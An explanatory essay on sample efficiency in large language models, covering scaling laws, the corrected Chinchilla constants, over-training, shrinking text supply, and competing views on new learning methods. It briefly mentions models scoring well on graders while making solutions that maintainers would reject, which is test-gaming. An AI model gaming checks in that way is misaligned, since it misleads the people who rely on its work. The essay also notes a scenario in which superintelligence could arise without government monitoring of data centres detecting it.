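# Sample efficiency, creativity and data limits in large AI models, and how close they come to the best possible learning

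## Sample efficiency and how it is measured

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A learner that masters a task from ten examples is more sample-efficient than one that needs ten thousand. Discussion now centres on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from far more text than any person encounters. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist, puts the gap at close to a million-fold in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), though others dispute that the comparison is fair. The discussion also covers how these models handle unfamiliar tasks, the supply of human writing, and whether a system that learns this way can produce new ideas.

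### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is its number of parameters.

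Training starts from random parameters. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have made the actual next tokens more probable, and adjusts the parameters in that direction. Developers repeat this across the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next in the text.

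The usual score is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero, while one that guessed evenly among 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14% in a typical case. Loss is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for ability. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that its models with lower loss also made fewer mistakes on three sets of test questions. The models were small and the questions easy, so the finding is weaker evidence about advanced reasoning.

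### Three things that go by one name

Arguments about sample efficiency often run together three quantities.

Efficiency in training from scratch is the amount of text a model needs to get from random parameters to a given loss. Most published measurements are of this quantity, as is the million-fold comparison with people. The model uses much of the text to learn what words and sentences are.

Efficiency in adding a skill is measured by how much more data an already trained model needs to become good at something new. Patel argues that this efficiency is also poor. By his account, each skill in a commercial model takes hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions and grading guides, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. His evidence is job listings and the data industry's revenue, which show that laboratories buy a lot of this material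 but not how much they need. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring that need by training a small model from Meta on additional mathematical text. The standard procedure, with 73 billion tokens, brought the model to an average of 39.2% on three mathematics tests. When they instead trained eight copies on several passes over only 4 billion tokens and averaged the copies' predictions, the group scored 40.6%. They put the reduction in data at 17.5-fold. At least in this case, much of the need for data came from the training procedure and not from the difficulty of the skill.

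In-context learning is when a model learns a task from the text in its input while its parameters stay fixed. Sample efficiency here is the number of examples or pages of explanation the model needs. A model trained on trillions of tokens may need only one page of description to follow an invented notation, because training gave it a strong prior, a set of assumptions about what notations are usually like. The model loses what it learned from the page once the page is removed from its input.

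A model can therefore need a lot of data in training but learn from only a few examples in its prompt, so measuring one kind of sample efficiency gives no evidence about the others.

### The scaling law

For training from scratch there is a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss falls along smooth curves as size, data and computing grow. They also found that larger models are more sample-efficient: a larger model reaches the same loss from fewer tokens. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the company DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

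L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, and it shrinks as the number of training tokens increases.

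In these experiments the models saw each token once, so D reflects both how much text a model has seen and how many training updates it has had. A large data term therefore does not prove that the model learned all it could from the text. A second pass or a better training procedure might still lower the loss on the same text.

The exponent β sets how fast returns diminish. At Hoffmann and colleagues' published value of 0.28, halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens. They note that theory would allow an exponent of up to 0.5 for this kind of training, and they call for future methods that raise the exponent. At 0.5, halving the data term would take four times as many tokens.

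Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter count raised to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4 divided by 4,870, or 0.083. Its token count raised to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7 divided by 2,520, or 0.163. Adding both to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the terms are 0.052 for size and 0.251 for data, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. The two models took about the same amount of computing to train. Although their predicted losses differ by only 0.06, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

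The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a printed chart and refitted the formula.

| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Size term for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
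| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to two causes. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected figures barely change the predicted loss, but they attribute more of it to the floor and less than half as much as before to a shortage of data. The 2022 constants therefore overstate how much a model like Chinchilla would improve with more data.

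Even the corrected constants are uncertain and not universal. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents are equal, and got 0.353 for both, with a floor of about 1.87. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out larger runs badly, and does worse the larger the jump in computing. Today's leading models are far beyond the range of the runs behind either column of the table, so conclusions about them from this formula are rough at best.

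### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Losses are hard to interpret, so researchers often express an improvement in loss in terms of data. The data-efficiency multiplier is how many times more data a baseline method would need to match the loss of a better one. Researchers calculate it from curves of loss against number of tokens for both methods. If the better method reaches some loss with D tokens and the baseline reaches the same loss with D′ tokens, the multiplier is D′/D.

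Kim and colleagues did this with 200 million tokens. Their baseline, a standard training recipe tuned as well as they could, reached a loss of 3.75. Stronger regularization (a constraint that stops a model from memorizing its data) brought the loss to 3.43. The baseline would need about 458 million tokens to reach that loss, so the multiplier is 2.29. Combining the predictions of many such models gave a loss of 3.17, which the baseline would reach at a little over a billion tokens, for a multiplier of 5.17. Both improved losses are estimates for models of unlimited size. The best systems the team actually trained had multipliers of 2.09 and 3.75.

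Data multipliers look more dramatic than the differences in loss behind them. If two methods have the same loss floor and exponent β and differ only in the constant B, the multiplier is the ratio of their Bs raised to the power 1/β, regardless of the amount of data. With an exponent near 0.235, about what Kim and colleagues found, cutting B by a third is worth roughly five times the data. If a method raised β, its multiplier would grow with the amount of data. Their three recipes had nearly equal exponents, which suggests a constant multiplier, although each curve rests on only four amounts of data and Kim and colleagues expect the fits to be noisy. Much of the disagreement about future progress is over whether anyone will find a method that raises β.

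### Why laboratories spent data freely

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Each token requires two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to learn from it. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget can therefore use a larger model or more tokens, but not both. A compute-optimal model has the combination of size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

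Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using extra computing power mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computing power, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. The large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of measurements taken partway through long training runs to judge how short runs would perform, which made small amounts of data look less effective than they were.

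Their rule works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula's original constants implied about 70, and the corrected constants bring it back to 20. At the best split, a one per cent change in model size and a one per cent change in data affect the loss equally, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give 0.028 for both. The original constants give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, so they favour training on more tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the guidance and found that it holds up well.

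Laboratories then went far past 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget, which leaves out the computing needed to run the model. Each use takes computing in proportion to the model's size, and a popular model answers an enormous number of requests. With the corrected constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would match its loss if trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens. It would take about 30% more computing to train and half as much to run.

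Such a model is over-trained, meaning it has had more data than is compute-optimal for its size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in its table *training tokens per parameter*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025 among models whose parameters anyone can download.

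Developers could instead have trained larger models on less data. A model twice the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with a little over half the tokens, though the savings from size are limited, because a larger model can at most reduce the size term in the loss formula to zero. But it would cost twice as much to run, and the text it saved was nearly free. Current models therefore use so much data partly because developers chose to keep costs down, and their training figures overstate how much data the methods strictly require.

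That choice depended on a steady supply of fresh text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for training grows fourfold each year. Under the equal-proportions rule, four times the computing requires twice the data, so demand for text would double each year while the supply barely grew. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis argue in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) that training is already becoming limited by data, and that the classic split is no longer the best one across most of the range that matters in practice.

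Unlike in 2022, laboratories now have a reason to use less data. People disagree about whether, and how, they will overcome models' poor sample efficiency and the related limits on learning unfamiliar things and producing new ones. Some expect larger models, more computing and steady refinement of present methods to be enough. Others, including Patel, think that people learn along a different curve, which current models won't reach however large they become. It can also be argued that sample efficiency hardly matters, because a company can train a model once, however inefficiently, and spread the cost over billions of uses.

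## The view that present methods will overcome the limits

People who expect present methods to succeed can accept that models learn inefficiently. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the difference in sample efficiency is real. He could not fully explain it, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. Others expect the gap to shrink, partly through known techniques and partly through research that AI systems will do.

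### What human learning proves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity, and they do not expect a shortage of data to prevent it. *But won't we run out of data*, a page of the book's online supplement, points out that people use data much more efficiently than AI systems do, so more efficient learning is possible. In their view, if laboratories run out of data, the shortage will slow progress only until someone invents a method that needs less.

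Human learning shows that efficient learning is physically possible. The Sun likewise shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet decades of well-funded work have not produced a commercial fusion power station. Engineers also need a series of steps that they can find, test and afford from where they are now. Inventing a method could take two years or forty. Human learning also takes place in a brain that evolution shaped and that grows up in a body, and engineers may not be able to copy the efficient part on its own.

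Yudkowsky and Soares offer reasons to expect success. The field of AI is much older than language models and has often found new designs when old ones stalled. Skilled researchers now routinely earn seven-figure salaries, and private investment runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the efficiency figures in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement are for energy and computing, not data. AI hardware has become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and by one estimate the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A method can save computing and still need as much data as before. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and attributes most of the progress to more and better data. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that AI techniques might stop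 improving for a while.

### Four causes of the gap

One explanation for why models need so much data is that they start without the knowledge people bring to a new task, are smaller than brains, and do not practise inside a world model, and that laboratories have had little reason to use less data.

Prior knowledge explains the most extreme comparisons between human and machine learning. A teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn all this from the driving data. On this account, a fairer comparison for the teenager is a model that has already had broad training and can learn a new task in context.

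Amodei gives a similar explanation. He places the main training phase somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained model, already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A model that takes in a million tokens at once absorbs what a person would need days or weeks to read.

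Prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation if models that already have it still need a great deal of data for each new skill. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that if laboratories were close to a learner like a person, they would have no reason to train models in one office skill after another. Amodei answered a similar objection from Patel by comparing reinforcement learning with the history of the GPT models. OpenAI's early model GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalize to material unlike its training examples. Amodei thinks that reinforcement learning is now going through the same change, as training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said the practice tasks are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every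 skill.

He also said that Anthropic already sees skills carry over from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but he gave no measurements. Tom Reed (2026) is unconvinced. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he points out that laboratories have been scaling up reinforcement learning for well over a year, and he would have expected them to demonstrate broad generalization by now if they had it.

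Size, which makes models more sample-efficient, is easier to quantify. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives rough figures of 100 trillion connections for the human brain and 5 trillion parameters for leading models. If a connection is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. A person has only one lifetime of experience to learn from, so evolution may have favoured very large brains, whereas laboratories had plenty of text and chose smaller models. Self-driving cars are an extreme case because the network has to run on the car's own computer. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, about one for every 3,000 connections in the brain. Developers have to compensate for the small network by training it on an enormous number of miles of driving.

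Increasing model size alone can't close the gap if the scaling law is even roughly right. In the same essay, Patel calculates that a model with unlimited parameters would still need about a tenth as much data as a compute-optimal one, and he estimates that the human advantage is far larger than that. People who defend present methods therefore need the other causes to explain most of the gap.

One candidate is the lack of a world model. In the reinforcement learning that laboratories now use on language models, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each update depends on attempts the model has actually made. A system with a world model first learns from real experience how its surroundings respond to its actions. It can then rehearse many imagined attempts and compare possible actions before taking one. Such systems have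 learned some video games from a few hours of play.

Laboratories have so far had little need for world models in mathematics and programming, where running a real program usually takes less computing and is more accurate than predicting the result. A world model would help most where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics or managing a business. Nobody has yet shown one broad enough for a general language model to practise in.

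The remaining cause is that text was nearly free, so laboratories had little reason to use it sparingly. Known ways to get more from each page include training on the same text several times and training on new documents that a model writes from existing ones.

Most of these remedies use more computing, whether to train and run a larger model, to work through imagined attempts, or to generate synthetic text and train on it. Some techniques save both data and computing, but once researchers have found the easy ones, further savings in data will increasingly require more computing. Laboratories may be glad to make that trade, since their computing is growing much faster than the supply of text.

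The account is plausible but qualitative. Nobody has measured how much of the gap each cause explains, and the causes overlap, since a large model with broad training also has better prior knowledge. The central claim is also untested. Nobody has combined these causes in one system, and no existing system can take in something like a childhood's worth of experience and then learn to drive in a few dozen hours. A defender can reply, perhaps correctly, that such a system would cost too much to train and would not fit in a car.

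### Automated research

If the missing pieces need years of human research, AI might do that research much faster. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of AI researchers compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a system that can handle entire research projects by 2028.

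OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached the first goal by its own measurements, and sets a target of March 2028 for the second. By "intern" OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents, AI systems that work through tasks using software tools, now run for 3.1 working days in its research organization for every day of human work. This figure measures activity, and people still set the priorities and judge the results. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher has risen, but so has the available computing power, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these figures.

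Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) says this would involve a system that could plausibly build its own successor.

OpenAI says its automated researcher is meant to advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but does not single out sample efficiency. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He sees the new algorithms of recent years largely as discoveries made while scaling up, since meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing.

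Altman, too, expects something new, although he defends scaling. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling bets against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". On another occasion he bet that a yet-undiscovered architecture will be as large an advance as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was over its predecessor. The critic Gary Marcus took this as an admission that scaling is not enough. But Marcus's own account, *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, shows that Altman would use AI to help look for the breakthrough. His position is consistent if scaled-up models help find their replacement, though the method that overcomes the limits would then, strictly speaking, be a new one.

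Forethought, a research organization outside the AI laboratories, makes the fullest argument that automated research would solve sample efficiency. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a plan in which AI becomes superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then designs a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm. It gives four ways this could happen. The automated researchers could improve training from scratch, or make in-context learning good enough for a model to pick up a job as it works. They could also have models generate practice material from a small amount of real data, or search in parallel for an entirely new approach.

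Researchers can reuse the same data to test each new algorithm. Once an algorithm learned about as efficiently as a person, they could quickly gather enough data to train it for ordinary jobs. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in one occupation. Forethought is unsure that training from scratch will reach human efficiency, but expects some combination of the four approaches to do so.

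### Can an inefficient learner invent an efficient one?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether AI systems that lack human sample efficiency can do the research needed to achieve it, but leaves the question for a later essay. Forethought explains why they might struggle. AI will probably first match human researchers with the help of a vast amount of human writing about current techniques. Models are trained on millions of tutorials, answers and programs involving the transformer, as well as the paper that introduced it. A technique that AI has just invented will have no such literature. As AI systems change the field, less of their training will apply to it, and they could fall back below human level at using their own inventions. Forethought calls this loss the paradigm tax.

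A learner with poor sample efficiency gets little from a single paper, so writing up the discovery and adding the paper to the next model's training data would not be enough. AI systems could instead generate many varied worked examples, though such material is often less effective than human writing. They could also improve their training methods or make better use of in-context learning. Forethought expects these measures to slow progress but not stop it, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time rapid self-improvement takes.

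Its reply assumes that each new technique carries about the same handicap. Suppose that three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5⅓ months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if later techniques are stranger and harder to teach than earlier ones, the handicap could grow and cancel the acceleration. The arithmetic also assumes that progress would otherwise speed up. Forethought acknowledges that a shortage of computing power could prevent this, because some improvements may appear only in ever larger training runs. It also thinks that a lack of data could significantly delay the arrival of automated researchers, because there is plenty of data on programming but much less on choosing good research questions.

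Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could recognize a better learning algorithm if they found one. They would have to rank candidates by test scores, which a system can improve without getting better at the real task. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept. He also thinks that much of the past gain in efficiency came from better data. For most jobs, he thinks, there is no relevant record of people doing the work, so even a very efficient learner would have nothing to learn from.

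The lack of records affects how soon AI could learn particular jobs more than whether it could find an efficient learning algorithm. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the procedure that trained it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network it trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and keep only what transfers. AI research is itself a real job that laboratories can observe in full.

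Reed argues that evolution produced flexible learners by exposing them to a wide range of real problems, which a data centre lacks. Forethought answers that evolution selected people for hunting on the savanna, yet the resulting way of learning also worked for mathematics and medicine. Laboratories could start to settle this before they automate research, by checking whether methods that reduce the data needed for one group of tasks also do so for tasks that their designers never used.

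## The view that a different way of learning is needed

Some researchers expect current methods to keep improving but still fall short, because they think people learn by a better method than any laboratory now uses. The best known is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. He now leads Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion and is looking for such a method. He gave his reasons in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

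### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever finds it puzzling that models do well on hard tests yet make mistakes that seem inconsistent with their scores. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When asked to fix that, it brings back the first. He suspects this is partly because companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests used to judge their models. But this would matter much less if models generalized well, because practice on contest problems would then make them better programmers overall.

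Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing the techniques, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations. He says the second student has the "it" factor, which was there before the 100 hours began, but he does not define it. The analogy explains how a model can score highly yet have weak general ability, but it is not evidence that models lack "it".

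Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of people's advantage over AI models in vision, hearing and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so if people still learn them reliably from little data, inherited knowledge of the subject can't be the reason. He concludes that people may "just have better machine learning, period".

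The argument is about how much practice a learner needs, not how good it eventually becomes. Patel's observation that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and programming therefore does not answer it.

Sutskever names one part of human learning that current training mostly lacks: a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and learner drivers can similarly tell that they are driving badly without waiting for a score. Without a value function, a language model in reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until the grader scores its answer, and that single score is then used for every step. With one, a model that gave up on a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could immediately learn to avoid the choice that led there.

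Sutskever suspects that emotions do part of this work in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. The case concerns decisions rather than learning, so it supports the idea only indirectly. Patel also raised a difficulty that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported when it trained its R1 model, which is that a value function for half-finished lines of reasoning may be hard to learn because so many lines are possible. Sutskever expects deep learning to overcome this difficulty.

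Even so, he thinks the fundamental problem is generalization rather than a lack of value functions. In his view, a system could do the same things without them, "just more slowly". He said he has ideas about generalization that he cannot discuss in public. He reported good progress at his company but gave no results, so outsiders cannot judge his remedy. He also cautioned that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If that matters to how people learn, human efficiency will be harder to reproduce.

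### Old priors and new subjects

The argument from recent skills rules out inherited knowledge of algebra, but not older, more general inherited abilities that help people learn it. People evolved to track objects, picture movement in space, look for causes and learn from one another, and mathematics may draw on all of these abilities. People also invented the notation and teaching methods of mathematics, and presumably kept the ones they found easy.

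Video games are as recent as programming, and how fast people learn them depends heavily on what they already know. Players finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty when researchers masked the main visual cues to what its objects were. Some of the knowledge they relied on, such as that keys open doors, came from their own experience rather than from evolution. This result weakens Sutskever's inference but doesn't refute it, because programming has fewer familiar objects for learners to draw on.

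Sutskever's account of emotions also weakens his argument. In that account, emotions act as a crude value function that evolution wired in long ago and that still works in a world of exams and software. That would make them an old prior that helps with new subjects. He contrasts a "complicated prior" with something more fundamental, but a prior simple enough to help with everything is hard to tell apart from a better learning method.

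If broad training on text and video can give models the general abilities that people have, present methods may be enough. If engineers have to design those abilities, or find them through a search like evolution, present methods probably aren't enough. Trained models need practice in each new skill, which supports Sutskever's view, although Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment suggests that better training could remove much of that need. The argument gives good reason to think that people have something models lack, but weaker reason to think that it is an undiscovered algorithm.

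### Byrnes's simple algorithm

Steven Byrnes studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, made up of about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome and has changed little since humans and chimpanzees diverged, yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets.

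Byrnes expects the algorithm to be an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, which uses a world model. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which he thinks takes them quickly to the limits of what people know but gives them no clear way past those limits. Someone who doesn't understand a remark, by contrast, asks about it rather than simply learning to repeat it. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created a new sign language, whereas a language model trained without grammatical text would not produce grammar. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that in a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, artificial agents in a shared simulated world began using symbols with interpretable meanings, though they had seen no human language. Those symbols fell far short of a sign language, but the result suggests that the difference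 between children and language models lies partly in the task developers set and not only in the algorithm.

Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and speed would need something like one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He bases this mainly on his view of what the brain computes, not on the brain's sample efficiency. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, which he narrows to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. If each signal takes about one arithmetic operation to match, 10¹⁴ operations a second would be enough. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with that card could run a human-level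 AI, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

Training on the card would be harder. Byrnes expects it to take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations is 2 × 10²², which would take the card more than seven years at the speed above. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten or so data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks, which would still be very cheap.

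Memory is also a problem, because the card's 24 gigabytes could hold only about one parameter for every 2,000 connections in the brain. The claim therefore works only if a program can store what the brain knows in far less space. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objected that signals in the brain are sparse and that graphics cards run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way, so a count of signals may be a poor guide. If Sutskever's caveat about neurons is right, the estimate is too low for that reason as well.

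Nobody has demonstrated the algorithm. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories of the cortex conflict, and that the simulations built on them are toy models with no practical use. He takes this to mean that something important remains undiscovered. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, draws the opposite conclusion. Since 1949 researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none has beaten backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each parameter of an artificial network. Gwern also notes that the human brain looks like a larger version of other primates' brains. Byrnes takes humans' genetic closeness to chimpanzees as a sign of a simple algorithm, but one would equally expect that closeness if brain size made most of the difference.

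Gwern suggests that brains use the same general approach as today's networks but train very differently. They would have far more connections than their data seem to call for, and would learn in unusually large steps from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of experiences. This might push them towards solutions that generalize, but leave them memorizing little. Gwern proposes testing this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps at high learning rates, but reports no such experiment and rates the idea "unlikely".

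### Learning by watching, acting and choosing between them

In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes how efficiently people learn as proof that something better exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. He does not commit to whether it is a learning algorithm, an objective, an architecture or a combination of them. He thinks the key is to form abstractions and filter out noise. He sees the effort that laboratories put into selecting and cleaning data as a symptom of the problem, because a more efficient learner might do that work itself. The essay contains no experiment, and Gu is unsure whether efficiency, interpretability and robustness are causes or effects of one another.

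Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) offer a more detailed design, developed largely at Meta, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They object that a model learns essentially nothing after its release. Before release, engineers decide what it should learn from, in what order and by which method. A child makes those decisions without help, and may explore a toy, watch another child use it or ask an adult.

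Their design has three parts:

- System A learns from observation by predicting what it sees, hears or reads. Infants do this when they tune in to the sounds of their native language, and so does a language model in its main training phase. System A copes well with large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from correlations.
- System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it usually needs a great many attempts.
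- System M controls the other two. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and uses them to decide when to explore, when to plan, what to store and what to replay from memory.

The first two systems should each make up for the other's weakness. System A can give System B a compact description of its surroundings and a world model to plan in, so System B needs fewer real attempts. System B can collect the observations from which System A would learn most. A robot that combined them well could watch a video of a person doing a job, work out which movements of its own body would have the same effect, and practise those. Today's robots usually need a person to steer them through many examples first.

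Parts of this already work. Dupoux and colleagues point to MuZero and Dreamer, which learned world models of games, planned with them and reached superhuman performance. V-JEPA learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, and it has transferred quickly to some robot tasks. Engineers still fixed the training procedure in advance for all of these systems. Dupoux and colleagues say they have only a blueprint for the full system, and for System M in particular.

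They also disagree with Byrnes about where the efficiency comes from. He thinks the cortex starts from random settings, while they stress that no animal begins with a random network. They propose using simulated evolution to produce System M and the starting state of the other two systems. An outer process would propose a design, let it learn through a simulated life, score the result and adjust the design. Each life would yield only one data point for this process, so it might need millions of lives, each with millions of experiences. The finished learner might need little data, but finding it could take an enormous amount of computing.

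### Five years or a century

These researchers agree that a different way of learning is needed, but disagree widely about how long it will take to find. Gu hoped for major progress within a year. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out". Byrnes, with little confidence, says superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

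The same diagnosis can also support an even longer timeline. On this view, data efficiency, generalization, reliability, planning at several levels of detail, learning from video and continuous learning are all unsolved problems in basic science, and language models have made no real progress on any of them. Human-level AI is therefore held to be very unlikely within five to ten years, and beyond that nobody can tell whether it is 30 or 120 years away. The caution about dates is reasonable, since discoveries don't follow a schedule. But it also weakens the claim that human-level AI is very unlikely in the next decade, because a long-standing problem can be solved suddenly.

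Byrnes expects that, so the inefficiency of today's models does not reassure him. In his scenario, the new method looks like a minor research topic until shortly before it surpasses people. Getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work and two calendar years. The method would need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could build it, and a government that monitored large data centres might see nothing unusual.

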